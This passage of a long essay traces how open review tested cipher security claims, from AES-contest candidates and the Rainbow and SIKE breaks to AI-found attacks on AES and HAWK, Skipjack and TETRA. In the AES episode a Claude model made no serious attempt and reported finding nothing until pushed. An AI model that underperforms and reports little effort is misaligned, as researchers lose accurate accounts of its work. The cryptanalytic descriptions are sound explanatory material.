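The argument overlooks the fact that the procedure for turning a key into a process is public. An analyst can work out what a weak process would look like and how often the procedure will produce one. Wagner, Ferguson and Schneier (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of FROG*, did this and found three main attacks:

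| Attack on FROG | Data needed | Share of keys affected |
|---|---|---|
| Differential | 2^58 chosen plaintexts | 2^-33, or 1 in 8.6 billion |
| Linear | 2^56 known plaintexts | 2^-31.8, or 1 in 3.7 billion |
| Differential, against decryption | 2^36 chosen ciphertexts | 2^-29.3, or 1 in 660 million |

NIST's publications give different figures. Nechvatal and colleagues round the share of weak keys to 2^-30 and the work to 2^56, which is close enough. Dworkin, probably by mistake, gives 2^-56 as the share of keys vulnerable to the attack on decryption, which would make weak keys about a hundred million times rarer than the paper's abstract does. Schneier's *Announcement* (1998), posted four days before the Ventura conference, already gave 2^-33 for the first attack. Georgoudis read the full paper that week and took a figure of about 2^-30 from it.

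Georgoudis said on stage that an attack ought to work on more than a tiny fraction of keys, though he later called saying so a tactical mistake. But a national standard has many users, and the FROG analysts calculated that an attacker with enough targets could expect to recover a first key after 2^56.7 work. In *Re: Announcement*, a reply on the mailing list, Georgoudis (1998) made the better point that the analysts had shown some internal keys were weak but had not produced a user key that led to one. That was true, but FROG is probably still vulnerable. If the procedure spreads user keys evenly over the internal ones, about the same share of user keys will be weak. He also suggested an easy repair, which he thought might vindicate his principle of denying the attacker knowledge of the process.

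The Hasty Pudding Cipher (HPC) was difficult to analyse for a different reason. Its designer, Rich Schroeppel, conceded at Ventura that it was inelegant. In *The Hasty Pudding Cipher*, Schroeppel (1999) described his approach as using surplus mixing in place of detailed analysis, and he aimed for 400 bits of security, far more than NIST had asked for. He had also written in the specification that the chance of two ordinary-sized keys being equivalent, as keys in LOKI89 were, was negligible.

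In March 1999 David Wagner found a flaw in how HPC expands the user's key. HPC expands the key into a table, then mixes the table by repeatedly computing (A XOR C) + B, where A, B and C are table entries. The positions of A and C are fixed at each step, but B's position depends on the last eight bits of a value that keeps changing, so about once in 256 times B is the same entry as A. The sum is then (A XOR C) + A. Wherever C has a 1, A XOR C has the opposite bit to A, so the two bits add up to 1 whether A had a 0 or a 1 there. If this happens at certain steps, those bits of the key have no effect on anything that follows.

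D'Halluin, Bijnens and colleagues (1999) showed in *Equivalent Keys of HPC* that exactly 1 in 256 of HPC's 128-bit keys is weak. In a weak key of this length, 30 bits can take any value without changing the encryption. An attacker who knows that a key is weak needs 2^89 trials on average instead of 2^127. In a version with 56-bit keys, which the contest did not require, every key is weak and the average falls to 2^31.

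Schroeppel's fix for HPC was one extra line of code, which slowed key setup by less than 3%. NIST said it could not establish whether the modified cipher was secure. It counted the difficulty of analysing HPC and FROG in the available time as a disadvantage for each.

DEAL used DES as its round function. Richard Outerbridge, who presented it, argued that programmers could implement it on many platforms "almost overnight" because DES was already so widely used. He also acknowledged an attack by Stefan Lucks. NIST's report describes a claim that DEAL is no more secure with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit key. DEAL was also at least as slow as triple DES, the stopgap it would have replaced.

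### DFC and the limits of proof

The French candidate, DFC, offered mathematical proofs of security, and no other candidate had anything comparable. Its designers added a decorrelation module to each round and proved that the cipher resists a defined class of attacks, including basic differential and linear ones, if the subkeys behave as though they were random.

Outside analysts responded with differential attacks of a kind that the model did not cover. They attacked a version of DFC cut from eight rounds to six, using about 2^70 chosen ciphertexts and 2^129 evaluations of the round function. This is hardly better than exhaustive search for a 128-bit key, and it did not break the full cipher. The proofs were correct, but the attack undermined the idea that they could replace ordinary analysis. DFC's designers conceded that a cipher of this type has to be secure "heuristically" even without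 the decorrelation modules.

NIST rejected DFC partly because it found the cipher's security hard to assess and its safety margin low, and partly because the cipher was fast only on 64-bit machines. When NIST asked attendees at the Rome conference how useful security proofs like DFC's were, only Schneier answered. He said that they were helpful but only as good as their assumptions, and that he would not choose a cipher because of them.

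### What the tests of output missed

NIST's own contribution to the security analysis was randomness testing. James Foti of NIST presented clean results for all fifteen candidates in Rome on 22 March 1999. Wagner gave his talk on HPC's equivalent keys that evening.

The full results came out in September and were less uniform. *Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms* (Soto, 1999) describes nine sets of data for each cipher. For some, NIST encrypted random blocks, or blocks that were nearly all zeros or all ones. For others, it flipped a single bit of the plaintext or key and recorded which output bits changed. It cut the results into sequences of about a million bits and checked, for instance, whether ones and zeros were equally common and whether a sequence could be compressed. A truly random sequence fails each check about one time in a hundred, so Soto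 flagged a cipher only if its sequences failed clearly more often.

Nine ciphers received no flags, including LOKI97 and MAGENTA, the two against which NIST had verified attacks. Soto flagged CRYPTON, DEAL, FROG, RC6 and Twofish for small deviations, and HPC failed outright. So RC6 and Twofish, both later finalists, looked slightly worse in these tests than LOKI97 and MAGENTA.

The small deviations were almost certainly noise. Each cipher's data went through nearly 800 checks, so chance alone should produce some flags. The limit was 4 failures out of 128 sequences, and the worst result on a single check was 6 for RC6 and 7 for Twofish. Soto ran further simulations and concluded that these were statistical anomalies. Several other flags came from a test that discards unsuitable sequences, which left as few as 71 of the 128 and made a false alarm more likely. Soto still classed the results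 for the five ciphers as inconclusive and wanted more samples.

HPC's failure was real, and its rate is close to what weak keys would produce. When NIST flipped a single bit of a weak key, the ciphertext sometimes stayed exactly the same, which put a block of 128 zeros into the record of changes. Each sequence drew on 64 keys. If 1 key in 256 is weak, about 22% of the sequences should contain at least one, and the checks that HPC failed most often rejected 24%. Neither Dworkin nor Soto explains why NIST did not report this in March. By September, Soto could cite the Belgian team's analysis, dated 8 April, so NIST may have recognised the anomaly only after others had explained it.

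The tests had no realistic chance of exposing LOKI97's weakness. One of them did use the right input difference, because it flipped each plaintext bit in turn, including the top bit of the left half. NIST did this for 24,576 random plaintexts. But only about one pair in 2^56 follows Rijmen and Knudsen's pattern through 15 rounds, so the chance that the sample contained such a pair was about 1 in 3 trillion. In all, NIST examined some 15 million blocks of output per cipher, and the attack requires almost five billion times as many. Rijmen and Knudsen could calculate the pattern's probability from the design without encrypting anything.

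More data would not have helped statistical tests much in finding MAGENTA's weakness, which shows up only after the attacker has guessed half the key and stripped off four rounds. No general-purpose statistical test does that. Although failing such a test is good evidence against a cipher, passing it rules out only fairly crude faults.

### Uneven scrutiny

The finalists were the candidates in which nobody had found a significant weakness, but people had not studied all fifteen equally closely. Members of the Rome audience raised this when NIST asked how to compare safety margins. Schroeppel complained that only the 128-bit-block version of HPC had been analyzed and that Biham had declined to study it. Biham had written that he expected this gap in analysis not to affect the final choice.

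Some analysis of the candidates was unpublished. When someone in Rome questioned Biham's estimate for CAST-256, Biham said he knew of attacks on versions with more than 20 of its 48 rounds, and that he might publish them now that he had learned they were the best results. The next day Carlisle Adams, speaking for the CAST-256 team, said the best attacks he knew of reached 16 and 20 rounds.

NIST was somewhat inconsistent in how it treated ciphers that were hard to analyse. It said the complexity of MARS made it difficult to analyse in the limited time, almost the same criticism it made of FROG and HPC, but it still advanced MARS. MARS had no known attack and a large estimated safety margin, which were reasonable grounds for treating it differently, although the estimate depended on the analysis that complexity had made difficult. Nechvatal and colleagues also noticed that the public drew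 more confidence from the designers' reputations than from the type of cipher. They found no clear link between design family and security. Three of the seven Feistel ciphers had major weaknesses, and so did both of the unconventional ones. LOKI97 was weak despite being descended from two earlier, well-studied ciphers.

NIST checked the attacks on LOKI97 and MAGENTA and confirmed HPC's equivalent keys, but it reported the findings about FROG and DEAL as claims, without verifying them. It also warned that choosing a cipher as a finalist was not an endorsement of the cipher or its security, and that leaving one out was not necessarily a judgment on its quality.

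### The conditions that made the review work

Volunteers turned up serious problems in a third of the candidates in about eight months, at almost no cost to NIST. Six conditions seem to have mattered most:

- The object was fixed and fully specified. Analysts could calculate probabilities from the written design, and once MAGENTA's design was available, they needed less than a day.
- The designers had made a numerical claim, so a calculation on paper could show that they were wrong.
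- People largely agreed on what counted as failure, although the agreement was weaker at the edges, as in Georgoudis's dispute over attacks that work on very few keys.
- Analysts could publish without anyone's permission. Georgoudis would have preferred the FROG paper to appear after the conference, but he had no means of delaying it.
- Skilled rivals had a motive to look. All three authors of the FROG attack worked on Twofish, and four of the six who attacked MAGENTA had entries of their own. Rivalry can bias a judgment, and Schroeppel remarked drily that Serpent came top of Biham's ranking. It matters less for an attack, because other cryptographers can check the reasoning for themselves.
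- The sponsor could say no. NIST had not designed any of the candidates, wanted no more than five finalists and had no users relying on LOKI97, so it could drop the cipher without first proving that the attack was practical.

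## Encryption schemes that failed after years of open review

Outsiders broke LOKI97 within days, or at most months, of seeing its design. Other schemes have survived more than a decade of open review by skilled people and were then broken by attacks that run on an ordinary computer. This happened twice in 2022, during a later NIST contest.

NIST opened that contest in 2016 to find public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. A block cipher such as AES works only if both sides already share a secret key. Public-key schemes let strangers agree on one over an open line, or sign messages so that anyone can check who sent them. Each user publishes one key and keeps another secret, and working out the secret key from the published one requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Today's schemes mostly rely on factoring large numbers (RSA) or on a problem about points on elliptic curves,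 and a large enough quantum computer could solve both. AES is much less vulnerable to quantum computers, so NIST used it as the benchmark. An entry at security level 1 had to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, and an entry at level 5 at least as hard as AES with a 256-bit key. The contest ran much like the one for AES, but over more rounds.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. At security level 1, its public key is a list of 64 quadratic equations in about a hundred variables. Such equations are very hard to solve in general, but the signer knows a hidden structure that makes these ones easy.

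Ward Beullens recounts in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that researchers actively attacked Rainbow and its predecessors for some years, and that the results seemed to have settled after 2008. The NIST contest revived interest. During the second round, one group sped up an old attack and another showed that a different attack needed less computation than people had assumed, so the Rainbow team enlarged the scheme slightly. In the third round, Beullens cut the estimated computation needed to break level 1 by a factor of 2^20, about a million. The team replied that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements, and it remained one of three finalists for signatures.

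Then in 2022 Beullens published an attack that recovers a secret key for the second-round level 1 version in 53 hours, on average, on a laptop. Each attempt takes about three and a half hours and works roughly one time in 15. The enlarged version takes about 2^8 times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop, and less time with more machines. Attacks on levels 3 and 5 remained far from practical, although the estimated work needed to attack the enlarged versions fell by another factor of a million.

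Reviewers had missed a piece of linear algebra. Rainbow's secret includes a set of inputs for which every equation gives zero. Beullens noticed that an attacker can derive linear equations from the public key and a random guess, and that about one guess in 15 yields equations that some secret input satisfies. These equations eliminate most of the unknowns, and a computer can solve for the rest. He calls this a "simple observation". Mathematicians already had everything the idea required in 2005, though he used solving software that came later.

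The figure of seventeen years overstates the scrutiny Rainbow received, because for much of that time few people seem to have been making progress on attacking it. From the second round onwards, attacks on Rainbow needed less and less computation. That trend was probably a better guide to its security than its age, and someone who checked only whether it was still unbroken would have missed it.

Rainbow's designers could have enlarged it again, but at level 1 this would have made signatures 2.5 times as long and public keys 4.4 times as large. Beullens saw no reason to do this, because the repaired scheme would have needed more analysis before anyone could trust it and would have been less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the older, simpler scheme that Rainbow extends. His attacks do not seem to apply to Oil and Vinegar.

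### SIKE

SIKE lets two people agree on a shared key using SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Each person starts from the same public elliptic curve, follows a secret route through maps called isogenies to another curve, and publishes that curve. Finding a route between two given curves appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. In 2021 Craig Costello argued for SIKE in a paper subtitled "a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem".

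But besides the curve, each SIKE user also has to publish where their secret map sends certain points, so that both users can arrive at the same key. In conference slides, Castryck and Decru (2023) list earlier attacks on unbalanced versions of SIDH and on versions that reuse a key. These attacks had not broken the standard version, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the contest.

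Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru's attack appeared 25 days later. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post to NIST's public forum that day, gave a time of about 62 minutes to break level 1 on a single processor core. In the final version of their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru give much shorter times, partly because the software they used had improved. The early times for the higher levels come from Sutherland's talk *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022).

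| NIST security level | First version of the attack | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | about 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| 3 | about 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| 5 | about 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

Larger keys gave almost no protection, whereas Rainbow's higher security levels had not been broken. The attack code also solved a $50,000 challenge that Microsoft had set for a smaller version of the scheme, in under five minutes according to Sutherland. Anyone could check the result because the program produced the secret keys. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) describes how outsiders had rewritten the code to run on free software by 8 August.

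Castryck and Decru broke SIDH with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH. A map that starts from a pair of elliptic curves, treated as a single two-dimensional object, rarely ends at another pair, and Kani worked out when it does. The attack uses the published points to build one of these maps for each guess at a small part of the secret. The map ends at a pair of curves if the guess is right and almost certainly does not if it is wrong. An attacker can therefore check the secret a piece at a time instead of all at once.

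*A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports an independent discovery at about the same time. This suggests that several specialists were in a position to find the idea by 2022, although Luciano Maino, a member of the second group, had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project.

The general problem of finding a route between two curves is still unsolved, and Castryck and Decru stress that schemes that do not reveal the extra points, such as CSIDH and SQISign, are unaffected. Much of the decade of study had therefore provided evidence about a harder problem than the one SIKE depended on.

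### The record of AES

AES has a much better record. Its design has been public since 1998, and the best published single-key attack on the full cipher is only slightly faster than trying every key. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found it in 2011. For a 128-bit key, the attack needs 2^88 chosen plaintexts and about 2^126 steps, which makes it less than four times as fast as trying every key. For a 256-bit key, it is about three times as fast. Other attacks on AES-256 are much faster, but they work only if the victim encrypts under several keys related in a way the attacker has chosen, which a properly built system never does.

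Cryptanalysts also measure their progress by attacking versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. They reached seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 in 2000 and were still at seven in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a seven-round attack found by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind, but it requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts and does not reach the full cipher, so the 2011 result stands as of December 2026.

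More scrutiny is only part of the explanation. The designer of a block cipher can keep scrambling the data until no useful pattern remains, but a public-key scheme needs enough mathematical structure to let the private key's holder, and nobody else, decrypt messages. An attacker may find a way to use that structure. Attacks on reduced-round versions of a block cipher also give some warning. If the best attack breaks seven of ten rounds, the other three are a visible margin, though no one can promise that it will last. SIKE had no comparable measure of its margin, and the time needed to break it fell from impractically long to an hour in one step.

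### AI models as reviewers

The same Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found a more damaging attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's follow-up contest for signature schemes. HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding the attack took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person running it was not an expert in the field. The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical object behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK.

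The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, the smallest version. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, so both remain impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its claimed strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

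At first, the model made no serious attempt to attack AES. It reported finding nothing because AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and the next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas. Human cryptographers presumably make similar judgments about where to spend their time, so a cipher's reputation can reduce the number of people who test it.

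Mythos Preview discovered the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct, because nobody can run an attack that needs 2^105 plaintexts. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, since running the code recovers the key for the smallest version of HAWK.

### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be hard even for quantum computers. Two standards from NIST's contest rely on such problems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and the schemes faster but may also help attackers.

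Some cryptographers already distrusted this sort of structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that no expert would still recommend ideal lattices, a particularly structured type, as a foundation for security. A well-known 2012 paper had offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for a related problem, but its proof assumed that problems on ideal lattices are hard. Like DFC's proofs in the AES contest, the guarantee depended on its assumptions.

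On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of lattice results produced by an internal research version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI models also wrote formal proofs of 132 main theorems, which the Lean proof system checked. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Cryptographers had expected the work of an attack to grow roughly exponentially with n, the size of each structured component. With the new algorithm, it grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower for large n.

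ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256, where this advantage has not yet appeared. If the exponent were log n alone, the work would be 256^8, or 2^64, which would seriously threaten the standards. But other factors multiply the exponent, including one that grows with the number of components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation than that and are already impractical. Anthropic had shown its results to several of the panel's members two weeks before publication.

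CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but says it is an open question whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It also mentions separate new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems must be. Anthropic, however, reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other theorems strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

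NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to speed up their move to them. So the November papers did not change the standards or their approved key sizes, but they did weaken the argument that structured lattices are about as safe as unstructured ones. CIRG accordingly recommends the highest security level that each application can support, combinations of schemes that rely on different mathematics, and work on a wider range of standards. The alternatives are also uncertain. Keyfactor, a security company, describes an August result on Classic McEliece, whose underlying design dates from 1978. Researchers found the first reasonably efficient way to tell one of its public keys from random noise, though this has no immediate effect on its security.

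CIRG also wants systems built so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. Cryptographers call this crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and ongoing operations. It is a sensible response to the failures of Rainbow and SIKE because it does not depend on predicting which scheme will fail next.

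### How much a failed attack proves

One valid attack refutes a security claim, no matter who found it or how many experts had failed to find one over the years. Confirming that an attack is valid can take work. Keyfactor also recounts that an argument in 2026 seemed to threaten the main lattice standards, until three other researchers proved about two weeks later that it could not lead to an efficient attack.

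Failed attacks never prove that a scheme is secure, and their value as evidence depends on the attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new schemes have a serious flaw. Reviewers who catch nine flaws in ten will eliminate 18 schemes, leaving 2 flawed ones among 82 survivors, or about 2%. Reviewers who catch one flaw in ten will eliminate 2, leaving 18 flawed ones among 98, or about 18%. The claim that nobody has broken a surviving scheme is true in both cases. Likewise, to judge an AI developer's statement that testers found no serious jailbreak, a reader needs to know who the testers were, how long they tried, and what tools and access they had.

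When an AI model finds in 60 hours what experts had missed in two years, the experts' failure to break the scheme looks like weaker evidence that it is secure. The same doubt extends to other schemes that only people have examined. But if capable models then attack a scheme and fail, its survival means more than it used to, though how much more is hard to judge. A thousand runs of one model may share the same blind spots, so they don't amount to a thousand independent reviewers, and the AES episode shows that a model can report failure after hardly trying. Separate runs can still differ, as in the HAWK work, where one copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it succeed.

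Secrecy is now a further complication. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that point to P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. It also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has halted the companies' cryptographic research and proposed a "first look" at any future findings.

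There are good reasons to delay publishing an attack on systems that billions of people use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. When publication is delayed, though, outsiders who see no published attack on a scheme can no longer assume that its best-equipped reviewers have found none. Anthropic and OpenAI write that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but the public can trust a system on that basis only if it hears about the failed attempts. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The companies' joint statement does not include that information.

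## Secret ciphers: Skipjack and the TETRA radio algorithms

Cipher designers sometimes keep a design secret and ask users to trust the people who have seen it. Customers of a closed AI model are in much the same position. Two secret ciphers from the 1990s, both with nominal 80-bit keys, later became public, so outsiders can check what users had been told. Skipjack, a US government design, was about as strong as its invited reviewers had said. TEA1, a cipher for police and industrial radios, had an effective key of 32 bits, and a graphics card can try every key of that length in under a minute.

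### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Clinton announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting the police listen in with legal authority. Each chip had its own secret key, and a copy would be split between two government-appointed escrow agents. At the start of a call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a 128-bit string containing an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police who had intercepted the LEAF could unlock it by combining the two agents' shares.

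The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Skipjack, the cipher inside the Clipper chip, to encrypt 64-bit blocks under an 80-bit key in 32 rounds, and the government classified it as secret. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gives two reasons for the secrecy. Anyone who knew the design could build devices that worked with Clipper chips but sent no usable LEAF, and so get strong encryption without giving the police access. Skipjack also used techniques from the NSA's ciphers for classified information.

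To reassure a sceptical public, the President promised that respected outside experts would see the confidential details and publish their findings.

### The review panel

NIST invited eleven experts, according to a spokeswoman, and six declined. The five who accepted divided up the work between two meetings:

| Member | Employer | Individual work |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of tests |
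| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran the tests at the NSA; studied the cipher's structure and its resistance to differential cryptanalysis |
| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Compared Skipjack with classified NSA ciphers he already knew |
| David Maher | AT&T | Worked on a method of risk assessment |
| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Studied how well the chips resisted reverse engineering |

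The panel disclosed that Maher was also working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time. Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T was the only company ever to build a full product on the escrow system.

The panel met on 21–23 June and 19–21 July 1993 and reported on 28 July, a little over five weeks after it first met. Skipjack's designer gave the members a complete description of the cipher, along with the history of the design and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how the agency had tested it, and the members found the staff forthcoming.

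Brickell and colleagues thought a full evaluation of Skipjack would take many person-years. They had far less time than that, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The NSA reported that dozens of its analysts had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, and that the designers had removed features that merely hinted at a weakness. The head of the agency's evaluation team believed that only exhaustive search would break it. This account was impressive, but the panel was relying on the agency's description of its own work.

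The panel's own checks varied in value. Its members ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, which agency staff helped to program, and found that Skipjack's output looked random. This is weak evidence, since LOKI97 later passed similar tests. They also tried two suspicious keys, all zeros and all ones, found that neither was weak, and confirmed that Skipjack lacked a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key. In their most relevant check, they examined the cipher's structure and concluded that differential cryptanalysis would be no faster than exhaustive search. Outsiders could not check this analysis because the structure was classified and the panel could not publish its reasoning.

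They reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by exhaustive search in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.
- The cipher's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

The first conclusion rested on Skipjack's key being 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a Skipjack search will cost as much as a 1993 DES search after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, or in 2029. This forecast has held up reasonably well. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, estimate that a one-year search for an 80-bit TETRA key would need about 1.36 million high-end graphics cards. Probably only a government or a very large company could manage that, though the margin is shrinking. They also note that NIST has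 removed Skipjack from its standards as part of a move away from short keys.

### The flaw in the escrow system

The panel's interim report covered only the cipher. NSA staff had briefed the members on the LEAF, but parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so the panel left the whole system for a final report. Blaze found a flaw in Clipper's escrow system the following year.

Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him a prototype encryption card that used the same escrow mechanism, asked him to look for interesting applications, and agreed that he could publish his results. He did not know how Skipjack worked, and the LEAF's format was mostly classified. He could only send data to the card and see how it responded.

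Blaze wanted to know what stopped a user from encrypting with Skipjack while withholding a valid LEAF. The receiving chip was supposed to prevent this by refusing to decrypt a message until it had accepted a LEAF. Blaze tried altering single bits and reusing LEAFs from earlier sessions, and the card rejected them all. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the key for the call. It could only check a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could test random LEAFs on their own card until it accepted one, which took about that many tries. The other party's chip would also accept the fake LEAF, but the police could not get the key for the call from it.

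The New York Times (1994) reported Blaze's explanation that the flaw let two people have a conversation the police could not unscramble, but did not let a third party decrypt one. In a statement on Blaze's draft, NIST (1994) maintained that the government had met its basic design objective of secure communication that allowed lawful wiretaps. That claim was hard to reconcile with his result, at least in the case of users who wanted to avoid wiretaps.

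Blaze's result also undermined the first reason for classifying Skipjack. The government had kept the design secret so that nobody could build a device that worked with Clipper chips while defeating the escrow. Blaze showed how to do this with the government's card, without knowing how the cipher worked.

None of this contradicted the panel, which had not yet given a verdict on the escrow system. But members of the public who heard that independent experts had found no significant risk could easily have assumed they meant all of Clipper. Blaze himself thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because the government would have had to protect a growing database of keys and customers would have had to buy special hardware for something that software could do cheaply.

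### What outsiders found after 1998

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues released their first observations the next day, after several hours of analysis, as they mention in their note of 30 June, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). By 2 July they had found an attack on a modified version of Skipjack, though not on Skipjack itself. The cipher performs 320 XOR operations to encrypt a block. If three particular ones are left out, an attacker can recover the key in about a million steps with about 500 chosen plaintexts, which a personal computer could do in seconds.

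The best-known attack came from three of the same researchers. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, expanded on a paper they had given in 1999. The differential attack on LOKI97 used a pattern of differences that occurs more often than it should. Their attack on Skipjack uses a pattern that can never occur. Skipjack treats each block as four 16-bit words, and the argument covers 24 of the rounds:

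1. If two blocks enter round 5 differing only in the second word, their fourth words are always identical after round 16.
2. If two blocks come out of round 28 differing only in the first word, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have differed after round 16.
3. No pair of blocks can meet both conditions. If decrypting with a trial key implies that a pair did, the trial key is wrong.

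An attacker who eliminates wrong keys this way can break 31 of the 32 rounds with the work of about 2^78 encryptions, a quarter of what exhaustive search takes. The attack also needs at least 2^34 chosen plaintexts and more than two million terabytes of memory. It does not extend to all 32 rounds, because each pair of texts then rules out only about 2^16 keys but takes at least 2^32 computations of Skipjack's basic scrambling step to analyse. Eliminating the wrong keys would therefore take longer than trying every key.

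Nobody has found a practical shortcut against the full cipher, so the panel's verdict on its strength held up. But the public could not have learned from the panel's report how narrow the margin was, because Brickell and colleagues gave no figure for how many rounds they or the NSA could break. An attack on 31 of 32 rounds leaves a margin of one round, compared with three out of ten for AES-128. The NSA may have judged very precisely how many rounds it needed, or it may have been somewhat lucky.

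Open review also corrected some of the attacks. A second group, which included Lars Knudsen and David Wagner, reported attacks on Skipjack, including one on 28 rounds. In 2001 Louis Granboulan found a problem in several of them, including the 28-round attack.

### The TETRA algorithms

Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA) is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 and published most of it, but kept the ciphers secret. Only approved manufacturers could see the ciphers, after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and they had to protect their radios against reverse engineering. This secrecy went against Kerckhoffs's principle, but ETSI says it was common practice in the early 1990s.

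TETRA uses stream ciphers, which generate a long string of bits from the key and XOR it with the message. ETSI offered different ciphers to different customers, and it added three more in 2022:

| Cipher | Intended users | Nominal key | Known reduction in key strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users, including critical infrastructure | 80 bits | Reduced to 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European emergency services | 80 bits | None |
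| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe | 80 bits | None |
| TEA4 | Commercial users; hardly used | 80 bits | Reduced to 56 bits |
| TEA5 | Successor to TEA2 | 192 bits | None |
| TEA6 | Successor to TEA3 | 192 bits | Reduced by 9 bits |
| TEA7 | Successor to TEA1 and TEA4 | 192 bits | Reduced to 56 bits |

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first in-depth public analysis of TETRA. The three researchers, from the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, exploited software flaws in an ordinary Motorola radio to recover TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3, along with TETRA's authentication functions.

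TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key into 32 bits before it encrypts anything, and then uses only those 32 bits. This cuts the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try by a factor of 2^48, or about 280 trillion. Meijer and colleagues searched all 2^32 remaining keys in 52 seconds on one graphics card. An eavesdropper can do this without transmitting anything, and can also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. The compression was deliberate, and Meijer and colleagues consider it obvious to anyone who sees the algorithm.

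The public nevertheless did not learn of the weakness for more than 25 years. The manufacturers knew about it, as did researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, who had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and did not intend to publish. Intelligence agencies may well have known too. The railways and pipeline operators that relied on TEA1 generally had no way to find out.

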